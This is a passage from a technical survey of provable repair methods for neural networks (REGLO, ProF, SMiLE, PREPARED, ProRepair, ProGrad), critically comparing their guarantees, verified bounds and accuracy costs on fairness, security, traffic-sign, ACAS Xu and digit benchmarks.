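Only the middle piece is above the threshold of 1. If one end of a pair lies in that piece, the outputs differ by at most 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2, which is allowed, so with exact bounds REGLO would leave the network unchanged. But the outer ends of the three pieces are 0.1 apart, and their outputs differ by 0.24, which is more than is allowed. Extending each repaired region by half the longest shift in every direction would cover such pairs, because one end of each would then lie inside the region.

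For networks without linear regions, such as those using tanh, REGLO samples points to find steep areas. The guarantee is then weaker, with ε replaced by a larger limit that grows with the size of the weight change.

### Finding a repair is easy

Fu and colleagues also prove that REGLO is complete, meaning that the program in step 3 always has a solution. One solution is to set all the last layer's weights to zero, so that the network gives the same output for every input. When REGLO minimises a norm other than l1 or l-infinity, its solver starts from this solution.

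Zhang and Sun use the same fact in training. They begin with a network whose weights are close to zero, verify that it is fair, and then train it with updates that preserve fairness.

Withholding the sensitive attribute from the network is another trivial way to satisfy individual fairness, as Boetius and Leue point out. This is known to be insufficient for fairness in practice, since other features may be correlated with the attribute.

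The difficult part of such a repair is therefore to preserve accuracy, which the completeness theorem does not address.

### German Credit: no proof for the stated limit

The first experiment used a network that classifies applicants in the German Credit data set as good or bad credit risks. The score could change by at most ε = 0.01 when only an applicant's age changed. Fu and colleagues tested the whole input region and four age groups separately. They found steep regions by random sampling, without listing them all, and repaired 30, so the guarantee covers only those 30.

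To evaluate the result, they ran a gradient-based attack from sampled inputs to find pairs with large differences, and used the twin network to compute an upper bound. The true worst difference lies between the largest difference the attack found and this upper bound. The original accuracy was 76.6%.

| Ages | Largest difference found, before | Largest difference found, after | Verified bound, after | Accuracy, after |
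|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.31 | 0.028 | 0.29 | 75.6% |
| up to 24 | 0.15 | 0.009 | 0.08 | 76.3% |
| 25 to 54 | 0.68 | 0.0053 | 0.039 | 69.3% |
| 55 to 64 | 0.24 | 0.0065 | 0.057 | 75.7% |
| 65 and over | 0.33 | 0.0101 | 0.065 | 75.7% |

The repairs greatly reduced the differences, but every verified bound is still above the stated limit of 0.01, so none of the five networks is proven fair at that limit.

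The attack found a pair whose scores differ by 0.028, nearly three times the limit, so the network repaired for all ages violates the specification. Yet Fu and colleagues report that 0.0% of the sampled pairs were violations. Rounding could explain this if fewer than one pair in 2,000 broke the limit, or the two figures may come from different samples. The network for people aged 65 and over also exceeds the limit, by 0.0001.

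The paper describes the loss of accuracy as at most 0.9%, but for ages 25 to 54 it was 7.3 percentage points. The repaired network's accuracy of 69.3% is no better than that of a network that approved everyone, which would be right about 70% of the time because 700 of the 1,000 applicants in the full data set are good risks.

Still, REGLO did better than fine-tuning on counterexamples, which lowered accuracy to 68.3% for all ages and left violations in 57.4% of sampled pairs. It was also more accurate than CertiFair (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022), a training method that adds a penalty for unfairness to the loss. The two versions of CertiFair left violations in 4.94% and 13.59% of sampled pairs. The evaluation did not include a network that does not receive the applicant's age.

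### Security data and traffic signs

The second experiment used three data sets from *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021). The classifiers detect Twitter spam accounts, Twitter spam links and websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency. Chen and colleagues train a sum of logical rules instead of a neural network. A rule might lower the suspicion score if a site does not use WebAssembly and runs at most one background process. Whenever a solver finds a pair of inputs that violates the specification, they add a constraint and continue training.

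Fu and colleagues ran both methods on their own machine:

| Data | REGLO: accuracy, time | Chen and colleagues: accuracy, time |
|---|---|---|
| Mining websites | 98.2%, 3 s | 98.1%, 139 min |
| Spam accounts | 93.1%, 3.5 min | 92.2%, unfinished after 24 h |
| Spam links | 98.6%, 8.7 min | 96.5%, 130 min |

The REGLO paper reports that its networks satisfied the specification on all three data sets, but it does not list the verified bounds. These classifiers have only 7 to 25 input features, so a full search is more realistic for them than for image classifiers.

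REGLO is clearly faster, but its advantage in accuracy is less certain. Chen and colleagues reported 99.8% accuracy on the mining websites for a classifier that satisfied the same kind of limit. Their median training time for spam accounts was 29 hours, so a 24-hour cutoff was likely to stop the run early. On that data set, REGLO wrongly flagged 9.2% of legitimate accounts, compared with 2.3% for the unfinished classifier.

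The third experiment used a convolutional network for German traffic signs. The property required that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 change the scores by at most 0.5. For each class, the region was a box containing the middle 40% of the training values for every pixel. Fu and colleagues again repaired 30 randomly chosen areas and reported results for three classes. The largest score changes found fell from between 5.6 and 8.3 to between 0.08 and 0.2, well within the limit. The verified bounds fell from more than 230 to between 2.3 and 7.6, still about 5 to 15 times the limit. Accuracy fell from 98.1% to 97.4%, 96.0% and 90.9% in the three cases.

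### ProF: the same decision for similar people

While REGLO limits the difference between scores, ProF, the tool introduced in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* in May 2026, requires decisions to be the same. For each person x in a list of repair inputs, ProF considers the set S(x) of similar people, who differ from x in sensitive attributes and, in some versions, slightly in one other feature. The network approves a person if its output is at least 0, so its outputs on S(x) must be either all nonnegative or all negative.

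The repair has two steps. The first computes an interval for each value in the last hidden layer that holds throughout S(x). ProF then adjusts the earlier layers by gradient descent to narrow these intervals, using a small set of training data to preserve accuracy. Everyone in S(x) would get the same score if the intervals shrank to single points, but in practice they do not, so this step alone proves nothing.

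The second step changes the last layer with a mixed-integer program. Each repair input has one on/off variable, which selects "all approved" or "all refused", so the number of these variables does not depend on the size of the network.

Simple intervals would make the repair larger than necessary, as the paper's small example shows:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂),  y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂,

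with x₁ between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Each hidden value can reach 14, so the intervals allow y to fall to −1.8. But h₁ and h₂ cannot both be 14, since one needs x₂ = 1 and the other x₂ = −1. The true minimum is −0.6.

ProF therefore uses symbolic bounds, which limit each hidden value by a linear function of the inputs:

h₁ ≤ 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2,  h₂ ≤ 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2.

When the program adds these, x₂ cancels, and h₁ + h₂ is at most 19.6 instead of 28. To keep y nonnegative, the two output weights must change by a total of 0.098 with the symbolic bounds, compared with 0.129 with the intervals and 0.075 if the hidden values were known exactly. The unknown weights still multiply unknown hidden values, and ProF removes these products using linear programming duality, as REASSURE does.

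Any solution to the program gives a network that is provably fair on every S(x) in the list. A solution always exists, because ProF can set the last layer's weights to zero and use the bias to approve everyone.

### What ProF proves and what it measures

The experiments covered nine combinations of data set and sensitive attribute, including income prediction (Adult), credit risk (German Credit) and predicted reoffending (Compas). Each repair used 100 people from the training data. Before repair, the networks treated an average of 9.2% of them unfairly. ProF reduced this to zero in every case, taking an average of 18 seconds. Three methods without guarantees left between 2.8% and 3.6% treated unfairly. ProF lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points.

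The abstract also reports 93.16% generalization "on the entire input space". This is the relative reduction in the share of inputs with an unfairly treated counterpart, which fell from 4.79% to 0.33% in a random sample of 100,000 inputs. The best competing tool lowered the share to 1.31%. The proof covers only the sets around the 100 repair inputs.

In five of the nine cases, the random sample still contained unfair inputs, so those networks are not fair everywhere. Results varied more with directed searches than with random sampling. Four testing tools found 84% to 95% fewer unfair inputs on average after the repair, but for race in the Adult data, one of them found only 26% fewer.

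On German Credit, neither random sampling nor the testing tools found any unfair inputs after the repair. The repaired networks for age and gender both had an accuracy of 69.67%, down from 72.67%. The reported figures do not rule out that the repaired networks approve everyone, which could produce these results.

Some versions of the specification could not reasonably hold for the whole input space. In one, two people count as similar if their working hours differ by at most one hour a week. Enforcing this version everywhere would stop working hours from affecting the decision, because any larger difference can be broken into steps of an hour or less. ProF avoids this problem by imposing the requirement only around the chosen people.

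### Proofs for the whole input space

*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) proves pairwise properties for all inputs, but it trains a network with a special architecture instead of repairing an existing one. A large main network computes a set of features, and two much simpler models compute a lower and an upper limit for each feature. A clipping step then keeps each feature within its limits. A solver can ignore the main network because the output layer receives only values within these limits, whatever the main network computes.

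After ordinary training with a penalty for violations, SMiLE repeatedly searches for pairs of inputs that violate the property and adjusts the simple models and the output layer, until the solver proves that no such pair remains. An earlier version corrected only the output layer, which Francobaldi and colleagues found ineffective for pairwise properties. REGLO also changes only the output layer, which keeps its optimization problem convex.

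The SMiLE experiments covered global robustness, fairness by race, and monotonicity, which requires that raising an input never lowers the output. Wurm notes that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks. Every reported SMiLE network had zero violations over the whole input space.

The proof also makes it quick to check individual answers from a two-class classifier. If no allowed change to the input can move the score by more than ε, then no allowed change can alter the predicted class when the score is further than ε from the decision boundary. The system can accept such answers immediately and warn the user about the rest. Checking 1,000 images this way took 0.03 seconds on a task of recognising the digit zero, compared with 11.2 seconds for CROWN-IBP, which certifies each image separately.

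This guarantee lowered accuracy on clean images. When each pixel could change by 0.1, SMiLE classified 95.9% of them correctly, while CROWN-IBP and an ordinary network both reached 99.6%. Under attack, the ordinary network fell to 66.8% and SMiLE to 92.2%. CROWN-IBP stayed at 99.3%, but its training enforces robustness only around the training images.

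## 2024–2026: repairing through bounds on the network's output

APRNN cannot repair a region with many dimensions because it has to list the region's vertices. Newer tools describe the region as a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each input. They calculate bounds on the outputs that hold throughout the box, and change the weights until those bounds satisfy the specification.

### Bounds instead of vertices

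The simplest such calculation is interval bound propagation. If each input to a layer differs from a reference value by at most ε, each output differs from its own reference value by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights in its row. Applying a ReLU to an interval means applying it to both limits. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes how to use these intervals to find the smallest possible lead of the correct class over each other class. Linear bound propagation is more precise. According to *Verified SHAP* (2026), it carries two linear functions backwards from the outputs to the inputs, instead of intervals forwards.

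The limits enclose every output the network can produce on the box. If the specification allows every output within them, it holds on the whole box, even if neurons switch on or off between inputs in the box. Computing interval bounds for a box around a 784-pixel image takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

The disadvantage is that the bounds may also include outputs that the network never produces. In Fu and Li's toy network, y = a·ReLU(z₁) + b·ReLU(z₂), both z₁ and z₂ can reach 2 on the unit square, but at different corners, (1, 1) for z₁ and (1, 0) for z₂. Interval bounds combine the two maxima anyway and give y ≤ 2a + 2b. With a = b = 1, the bound is 4, while the true maximum is 3. Lowering the bound to 2 takes a total weight change of 1, twice as much as the exact repair.

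Sometimes the bound rules out every repair even though one exists. Suppose y must also be at least 1.7 at (1, 1) and at least 1 at (1, 0). The exact repair, a = 0.5 and b = 1, meets both requirements. With the bound, b must be at least 0.5 and a + b at most 1, so y can be at most 1.5 at (1, 1), and a method that relies on these bounds would find no repair.

It helps to cut the square at x₂ = 0.5 and bound the halves separately. The constraints become 2a + 1.5b ≤ 2 and a + 2b ≤ 2, and now a = 0.625 and b = 0.5 satisfy all the constraints. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* points out that loose bounds cause more trouble when one repair has to cover many inputs at once.

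### PREPARED: bounds with unknown weights

Verifiers calculate bounds on a network's output for known weights, but in a repair the weights are unknown. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, express the bounds as linear constraints on the new weights. Their tool, PREPARED, then uses a linear program to find the smallest change to the weights.

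For example, a network with one neuron might compute y = v·ReLU(w·x), with w = 2, v = 1 and x between −1 and 1. Its output must be at most 1, but it reaches 2 at x = 1. The largest value of ReLU(w·x) on the interval is |w|, so a repair with positive v must satisfy v|w| ≤ 1, which is not linear because it multiplies two unknowns. If v is fixed at 1, the constraint becomes two linear inequalities, w ≤ 1 and −w ≤ 1. The smallest change to w that satisfies both lowers it to 1.

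Fixing w at 2 instead gives v = 0.5. Lowering both weights by only about 0.38 each would be enough, but a linear program cannot search for that repair. APRNN would have to keep the neuron either on or off throughout the interval, which would take a total change of at least 2 even if it could also change biases.

For a deeper network, PREPARED builds the linear program as follows:

1. The user chooses the first layer to change. The layers before it stay as they are, and an ordinary bound propagation tool computes fixed limits on the values that enter the chosen layer.
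2. Suppose one of these values lies between l and u, and w is the unknown weight that multiplies it. The program adds a variable that must be at least lw and at least uw. The sum of these variables and the bias is an upper limit on the neuron's input. The lower limit works the same way with the inequalities reversed.
3. After a ReLU, the upper limit must be at least 0 and at least the upper limit before the ReLU. The lower limit is the earlier lower limit multiplied by a constant c between 0 and 1.
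4. Later layers keep their weights, and only their biases may change. A positive weight turns an upper limit into an upper limit, while a negative weight turns it into a lower limit.
5. The limits on the outputs must satisfy the specification.

The bounds in the second step are exact for any new weights, but the lower limit in the third step may not be. The highest valid limit is the larger of 0 and the earlier lower limit, which a linear program cannot express. PREPARED therefore fixes c in advance. With c = 0, the limit is always 0, which is too low for a neuron that stays on. With c = 1, the limit is exact for a neuron that stays on, but falls below 0 for one that can switch off.

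The size of the linear program grows polynomially with the size of the chosen layer and the layers after it, regardless of how many layers come before. For a layer of 100 neurons that receives all 784 pixels of a digit image, the second step uses about 314,000 constraints. APRNN needed 6.5 million inequalities to fix the pattern of such a layer, even when only 16 pixels could vary.

PREPARED can also handle specifications that contain "or", but it then needs a mixed-integer program, which may take exponential time. Its formula requires the same option to hold throughout a region. For property 8 of ACAS Xu, for example, the bounds would have to show either that the network advises "clear of conflict" everywhere in the region or that it advises "weak left" everywhere in it, unless the user divided the region first.

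Unlike APRNN, PREPARED does not need activation functions with linear pieces. Tao and Thakur derive constraints for tanh, sigmoid and ELU (a smoother relative of ReLU) by bounding each curve above and below with straight lines.

### Competition benchmarks

Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on 12 of the 15 benchmarks from the 2022 verification competition. They left out two because they had not implemented sigmoid, and a third because the bound calculation ran out of memory. For comparison, they built two repair loops that stop when a verifier accepts the network. One retrains with DL2 and the other uses APRNN to correct individual counterexamples.

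| Task | Time limit | PREPARED | DL2 loop | APRNN loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair one violated property | 10 min | 423 of 423 | 185 | 117 |
| Satisfy all of a network's properties | 1 h | 62 of 66 | 45 | 48 |

PREPARED finished most repairs within 10 seconds, and no single-property repair took more than 45 seconds. On ACAS Xu, with a ten-minute limit, it solved all 47 single-property tasks, while the DL2 loop solved none and the APRNN loop solved 5. When each network had to satisfy all the properties at once and the limit was an hour, PREPARED succeeded on all 42 networks, the DL2 loop on 38 and the APRNN loop on 40. The shorter limit probably explains much of the difference on single properties.

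The competition provides no data for measuring accuracy, so nobody knows how much of the networks' other behaviour the repairs preserved. But Tao and Thakur could have compared the ACAS Xu networks' advisories before and after repair on random inputs, as in the SpecRepair experiments.

### Text and physics

PREPARED also repaired a 12-layer BERT (an early language model) that classified sentences as positive or negative. The goal was to make its answers provably robust to tiny input changes for 66 sentences, 60 of which already met the requirement. PREPARED achieved this for all 66 in 16 minutes, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 83.5%. The DL2 loop ran for more than three hours and left only 52 sentences provably robust, fewer than at the start.

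Another experiment combined PREPARED with ordinary training. The network predicted the flow of hot rock in the Earth's mantle on a 31 × 31 grid. The flow had to conserve mass and could not cross the outer boundary. After ordinary training, the average error in mass conservation on test data was about 10⁻⁵. PREPARED reduced it to about 10⁻¹², the same as in the simulation that supplied the data. The boundary error fell from 0.59 to 2 × 10⁻⁷, but the prediction error rose from 0.26% to 0.50%.

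The repair covered all weighted averages of the training states. The test states may lie outside that region, so these errors are measurements and not part of the proof.

### ProRepair: moving features into a box

PRDNN and APRNN usually change weights near the end of a network. Ma and colleagues argue that large changes there distort how the network classifies other inputs. Their tool, ProRepair, changes the earlier layers, which compute the features, and leaves the last few layers, which act as a classifier, unchanged.

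For each faulty input, ProRepair first looks for a proxy box, a small box of features that the classifier handles correctly. Suppose there are two features, and the answer is right if the first is at least as large as the second. Each box extends 0.1 in each direction from its centre, and the first is centred on the faulty input's features, (1, 1.5). In that box, the first feature minus the second can be as low as −0.7, so ProRepair moves the centre to the best corner, (1.1, 1.4), and tries again. After four moves, the centre is (1.4, 1.1) and the lowest difference is 0.1, so every point in the box gives the right answer. For a real classifier, ProRepair uses linear bounds to choose the corner and check the box.

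It then trains the earlier layers by gradient descent to move the input's features towards the centre of the box. Features within 0.1 of the centre must be inside the box, so the answer is correct. Training towards the nearest point of the box would be less reliable, because the distance to that point and its gradient shrink to zero at the surface, so training could stall just outside. The distance to the centre, however, stays above 0.1 until the features enter the box.

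When Ma and colleagues replaced the box with a single point found by gradient descent, the repairs corrected fewer similar inputs.

### Splitting the regions that fail

To repair a whole region, ProRepair alternates this procedure with bound propagation:

1. It computes linear bounds for the whole network on each region and finds the corner where they are worst.
2. It runs the network on that corner and, if the output really is wrong, adds the corner to a list of faulty inputs.
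3. It repairs the inputs on the list using proxy boxes.
4. It computes the bounds again and returns the network if they prove the specification on every region.
5. Otherwise it cuts each unproven region in half and starts again.

ProRepair cuts along the input that contributes most to the looseness of the bounds. It estimates each input's contribution by multiplying the input's range by the size of its coefficients in the bounds. An input with a range of 2 and a coefficient of 0.1 scores 0.2, while one with a range of 0.5 and a coefficient of 1 scores 0.5, so ProRepair would cut the narrower range. In a test on 36 ACAS Xu networks, ProRepair repaired all 36 with this rule, in an average of 150 steps. When it always cut the widest range instead, it repaired 34, in an average of 358 steps.

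Ma and colleagues prove that ProRepair returns only correct networks. The program always stops, because each unsuccessful round adds at least one piece and it ends once there are more than 10,000. But it can stop without a repair, either because it finds no proxy box or because gradient descent fails to move the features into one. The network may also be correct already, with bounds too loose to prove it. ProRepair makes a new list of faulty inputs in each round, so training can undo an earlier correction. It would not return the faulty network, but it might reach its limit before correcting it again.

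Ma and colleagues state that the running time is polynomial in the network's depth and width. This treats the number of pieces as a constant, but halving a box along each of d dimensions produces 2ᵈ pieces, so the limit of 10,000 pieces allows halving along at most 13 dimensions. In a region with hundreds of dimensions, the bounds must therefore be fairly tight before any splitting.

### What ProRepair repaired

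ProRepair repaired violations of property 2 in all 36 ACAS Xu networks tested. It took 1 to 21 seconds per network and divided the input box into 22 to 445 pieces. Some cases were hard to prove with bound propagation alone, so Ma and colleagues also used a complete verifier, which can settle any case given enough time.

Their abstract compares this with 8 repairs by the best existing method. That method was APRNN, which might have done better with other settings. Ma and colleagues did not run PREPARED or PatchPro for comparison. PatchPro, which Ma also helped to develop, had repaired property 2 on all 35 networks tested, although it added patch networks.

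They also use a stricter version of property 2, which requires clear of conflict to have the best score, whereas the original only requires that it not have the worst. A network that meets the stricter version therefore has to advise clear of conflict throughout the box. They did not measure the effect on other inputs because the training and test data are not public.

Gradient descent makes ProRepair much faster than tools that solve large linear programs. ProRepair took 1.8 seconds on average to repair 100 corrupted digits, compared with 9 seconds for PRDNN, 269 for APRNN and more than 4,000 for REASSURE. On large image classifiers with backdoors, it corrected 50 images in 1.2 to 2.3 seconds and was at least 80 times faster than APRNN wherever APRNN found a repair. These were pointwise repairs, which need no splitting.

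How many dimensions ProRepair can handle depends on how tight the bounds are. In one experiment, a chosen number of pixel values in a CIFAR10 image could each change by up to 2/255. APRNN never succeeded with more than 9 dimensions. The table shows how many of 50 regions ProRepair repaired with each of three ways of computing bounds, from loosest to tightest.

| Bounds | 20 dimensions | 80 | 120 | 160 |
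|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 49 | 22 | 6 | 0 |
| Linear, computed forwards | 50 | 48 | 45 | 34 |
| Linear, auto-LiRPA | 50 | 49 | 48 | 41 |

ProRepair also repaired 49 of 50 regions in which all 784 pixels of a digit could vary, but only by up to 0.001, compared with 0.1 in the tests with up to 16 dimensions. PatchPro had handled changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, using a separate patch for each image.

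### ProGrad: constraints on gradients

A specification may also limit how quickly the output changes. Tao and Thakur (2025), in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, enforce linear constraints on the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Their tool, ProGrad, enforces these constraints at a finite list of inputs and, like APRNN, holds the activation pattern fixed at each one.

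When the pattern is fixed, the gradient of a ReLU network is a product of its weight matrices, with zeros for the neurons that are off. ProGrad changes only one of these matrices, so the gradient is linear in the unknown weights. Biases do not appear in the gradient, but changing them can help to preserve the pattern. A linear program combines the constraints on the pattern and the gradient. The part of the network that ProGrad edits must be at the end and consist of fully connected ReLU layers, but the rest can have any differentiable architecture.

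For example, let y = ReLU(2x) + ReLU(3x − 1.8), and suppose the gradient at x = 0.5 must be at most 1. Only the first neuron is on there, so the gradient is 2. Lowering the first weight from 2 to 1 meets the requirement. But above x = 0.6 the second neuron is also on, and the gradient after the repair is 4. In a ReLU network, the guarantee covers only the linear region around each listed input.

Tao and Thakur used ProGrad to change the explanations that researchers derive from gradients. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the parts of an image that support a class. Integrated gradients give each word in a sentence a score for its contribution to an answer. The target for each noisy image that the network misclassified was the heat map of the clean image, and the target for each misclassified sentence was the word scores from a larger language model. The table shows the percentage of constraints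 met, then the accuracy on a standard test set.

| Network and inputs | Constraints met: before / best other method / ProGrad | Accuracy: before / after ProGrad |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet152, 100 images | 7 / 7 / 100 | 78.3 / 78.1 |
| ResNet152, 1,000 images | 31 / 34 / 100 | 78.3 / 77.4 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B), 200 sentences | 38 / 67 / 100 | 60.6 / 59.6 |
| Qwen3 (1.7B), 200 sentences | 36 / 38 / 100 | 85.9 / 88.1 |

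The repairs took 22 minutes for 100 images and nearly four hours for 1,000. Repairing the two language models took 10 and 32 minutes. None of the other methods, all forms of fine-tuning, came close to meeting all the constraints.

A correct heat map does not guarantee a correct answer, and Tao and Thakur do not report how many of the edited images and sentences the networks then classified correctly. They warn that someone could use ProGrad to tamper with a network's explanations.

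Tao and Thakur also trained a small network to approximate a curve whose slope must stay between −x and x. The training loss penalised errors in both the curve and its slope, but the network still broke the limits at 4.3% of the sampled points. ProGrad removed all these violations in 10 seconds and made the approximation more accurate. But the true slope touches its limits at four places, so a tiny error between sampled points could still put the network's slope outside them. Global robustness and safe control need limits on the gradient throughout a region, and they suggest adapting the methods of APRNN and PREPARED to provide them.

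### Certified training

Certified training uses output bounds to train a whole network. For each training image, the program computes the worst scores that the bounds allow when every pixel may change by up to ε, and uses them in the loss, much as ART does for a given set of regions. Training alone does not prove robustness, so a verifier then checks the network around each test image. The certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness.

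When the allowed changes are small, certified training reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly. *CTBENCH* (2024) reports that on handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.1, one certified training method reached 99.2% ordinary accuracy, compared with 99.5% for standard training. Another reached a certified accuracy of 98.5%. A network trained on adversarial examples resisted actual attacks on 99% of images, but its certified accuracy was almost zero. With larger changes, certified training still lags behind on ordinary accuracy.

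Certified training can make a network provably robust around most new images, but it does not guarantee in advance that any particular image will be among them. A successful repair guarantees the network's behavior in every region listed for repair, but not outside those regions.

Tao and Thakur compared the two approaches on 50 foggy images that a CIFAR10 network had misclassified. The network had to classify each image correctly even if every pixel value changed by up to 0.5/255. They fine-tuned the network with two certified training methods, SABR and STAPS, until a verifier confirmed this for all 50 images. Before fine-tuning, its ordinary accuracy was 79.2%.

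| Method | Images provably robust | Accuracy on ordinary images | Other foggy versions correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREPARED | 50 of 50 | 75.3% | 189 of 200 | 88 s |
| DL2 loop | 50 of 50 | 73.6% | 197 of 200 | 4,780 s |
| SABR loop | 50 of 50 | 57.1% | 200 of 200 | 38 s |
| STAPS loop | 50 of 50 | 57.4% | 197 of 200 | 15 s |
| APRNN | 5 of 50 | 79.0% | 113 of 200 | 20 s |

The certified training loops were faster and corrected more of the other foggy images, but they lost about 22 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, while PREPARED lost 4. The comparison puts certified training at a disadvantage, because it normally uses a full training set and here had only 50 images.

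The original network had also been trained with SABR, a certified training method that gives networks tight bounds. PREPARED changed only the last layer and relied on the bounds through all the earlier layers. Tao and Thakur did not repeat the experiment on a network with standard training, whose bounds would probably be much looser.

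## 2021–2026: what a repair does to the rest of the network's behaviour

Repairs with the same guarantee can reduce accuracy by very different amounts, as the comparison of PREPARED with certified training showed. Most provable methods try to preserve the network's behaviour on inputs outside the specification by keeping the weight changes small, but small changes preserve it less reliably than one might expect.

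### Weight changes and output changes

Each score in the last layer is a weighted sum of the features, which are the values from the previous layer. If a repair changes one weight by 0.1, the score changes by 5 when the feature it multiplies is 50 and stays the same when that feature is 0.

When several weights change, their effects add up. The score then moves by at most

- the largest weight change times the sum of the features' absolute values, and
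- the total weight change times the largest feature.

An l-infinity repair keeps the largest weight change small and an l1 repair keeps the total change small, but the effect on the network's scores also depends on the feature values, which neither repair controls. Goldberger and colleagues removed one watermark in two ways, by changing almost every output weight by about 0.32 or by changing a single weight by about 35. If all 150 features were 1, the first repair could move a score by 48 and the second by 35. When a repair changes an earlier layer, its effect also depends on the later weights and on which neurons switch on or off.

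A large weight change can also have no effect on the output. In Fu and Li's toy network, multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 makes a total change of 36.9 but leaves every output the same. The smallest l1 repair makes a total change of only 0.5 but moves the output by as much as 1.

A guarantee of minimal weight change means only that no smaller change to the chosen layer meets the specification. Someone who knows the features can use it to bound how far the scores move. For example, if no score moves by more than 1, an image whose class leads the others by more than 2 keeps its class. But the guarantee doesn't determine accuracy, which depends on how many images have a smaller lead.

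Ignoring weight distance is no better. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* describes a classifier trained on four points in the plane. A solver that was free to choose any new weights made it provably robust around one of those points. The repair changed the class boundaries considerably and altered the network's confidence. One remedy the paper proposes is to keep the new weights within a set distance of the old ones.

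### Patches compared with weight changes

Fu and Li compared REASSURE's patches with methods that change weights. They first repaired a digit classifier on images it had misclassified. They used PRDNN to change the first hidden layer, where they found it worked best. They continued fine-tuning and retraining until the classifier got every chosen image right. The table shows percentage accuracy on the test set, which was 98.0% before the repairs.

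| Images repaired | REASSURE | PRDNN | Fine-tuning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 98.1 |
| 20 | 98.2 | 97.1 | 78.6 | 98.4 |
| 50 | 98.5 | 96.7 | 67.0 | 98.7 |
| 100 | 99.0 | 96.1 | 81.9 | 99.0 |

The 50 repaired images came from the same 10,000-image test set, so correcting them raises accuracy by 0.5 points, which is REASSURE's entire gain. PRDNN corrected the same 50, so its accuracy on the remaining images fell by about 1.8 points, more than the table shows.

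Fine-tuning did worse with 50 images than with 100, so its single learning rate may have been a poor choice for the task. Retraining did at least as well as REASSURE throughout, though it offers no guarantee.

PRDNN's first-layer repair of the HCAS collision-avoidance network lowered its accuracy from 97.9% to 85.6%. REASSURE later repaired the same 87 regions and kept accuracy at 97.8%.

The largest difference was in watermark removal. Fu and Li could not run Goldberger and colleagues' code, so they tested the repaired networks that came with it. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 87.5% after the removal of one watermark, 57.1% after five and 5.1% after 100. Random guessing would score about 10%. REASSURE removed all 100 and kept accuracy at 96.8%, even though it had to produce a particular new label for each watermark, while Goldberger and colleagues' solver could produce any new label.

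REASSURE patched an intermediate layer of a ten-class version of AlexNet, an older image classifier. Correcting 50 difficult photographs this way lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 81.3%, whereas PRDNN, which changed the last layer, lowered it to 68.9%.

REASSURE's accuracy had already fallen to 81.3% after 20 repairs, although the class probabilities had changed by only about 0.001 on average. At least 1.8% of the predictions must have changed, so many of those images must have been close to a class boundary, where even a small change in the function can make a prediction wrong.

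### Protecting other inputs and helping similar ones

Tao and colleagues measured whether a repair for 100 foggy digits also improved accuracy on similar inputs. Each cell shows the accuracy lost on clean digits, then the accuracy gained on other foggy digits, in percentage points.

| Network | APRNN | PRDNN | REASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 100 neurons wide | 1.3 / 31.5 | 2.1 / 23.3 | 0 / 0 |
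| 9 layers, 100 neurons wide | 2.7 / 19.1 | 9.6 / 9.2 | 0 / 0 |
| 9 layers, 200 neurons wide | 1.4 / 24.7 | 3.9 / 6.6 | 0 / 0 |

Both of REASSURE's zeros occur because a change that affects only one small region leaves the answers outside it as they were, whether right or wrong. This trade-off is worthwhile if the faults are unrelated, but if fog causes all of them, correcting 100 images one by one does little for the next foggy image.

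The two tools that modify weights changed the same layer only on the second network, where APRNN still had the better result on both measures.

A method that changes the whole function can do well on both measures. Ma and colleagues ran 15 repairs on a digit classifier, each with 100 images. Fourteen of the repairs each used a different corruption, such as blur or rotation, and one used unaltered digits. The table shows average percentage accuracy.

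| Network | Clean digits | Other digits of the repaired kind |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3 | 75.3 |
| REASSURE | 96.3 | 75.4 |
| PRDNN | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| APRNN | 93.4 | 80.3 |
| ProRepair | 95.6 | 88.1 |

The averages don't show that PRDNN and APRNN each lowered accuracy on other digits of the same kind in 8 of the 15 repairs. After APRNN corrected 100 sheared digits, for instance, the network classified 86.1% of other sheared digits correctly, down from 91.1%. ProRepair improved accuracy in all 15 cases, though sometimes only slightly.

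REASSURE, APRNN and ProRepair each did best in a comparison run by their own developers, who also chose the layers and settings for the competing tools.

### Which layer to change

No one layer was consistently the best to repair with PRDNN. Repairing late layers reduced accuracy the least on SqueezeNet, but the middle layer did better than the last on foggy digits, and the first did better than the last on HCAS.

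Changing either the last layer or an early layer can affect the network's output on every input. Changing the last layer moves the boundaries between classes but does not change the features. Changing an early layer changes the features, and later layers may amplify the effect.

Ma and colleagues prefer to repair early layers because of how features cluster. In a trained classifier, images of the same class have similar features, so they form a cluster. ProRepair moves the faulty images' features into the right cluster, while APRNN moves the boundaries, which can merge clusters that were separate. In one backdoor repair that they examined closely, the network lost about 40% accuracy with APRNN and 1.5% with ProRepair.

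The full results cover two kinds of network, four data sets and three triggers. On the ResNet18 networks, APRNN lost between 0.7 and 40 points of accuracy. On the VGG networks, it lost between 39 and 92 points in the cases where it found a repair. ProRepair never lost more than 5 points. But on ResNet18 with CIFAR10, APRNN lost less accuracy than ProRepair for two of the three triggers.

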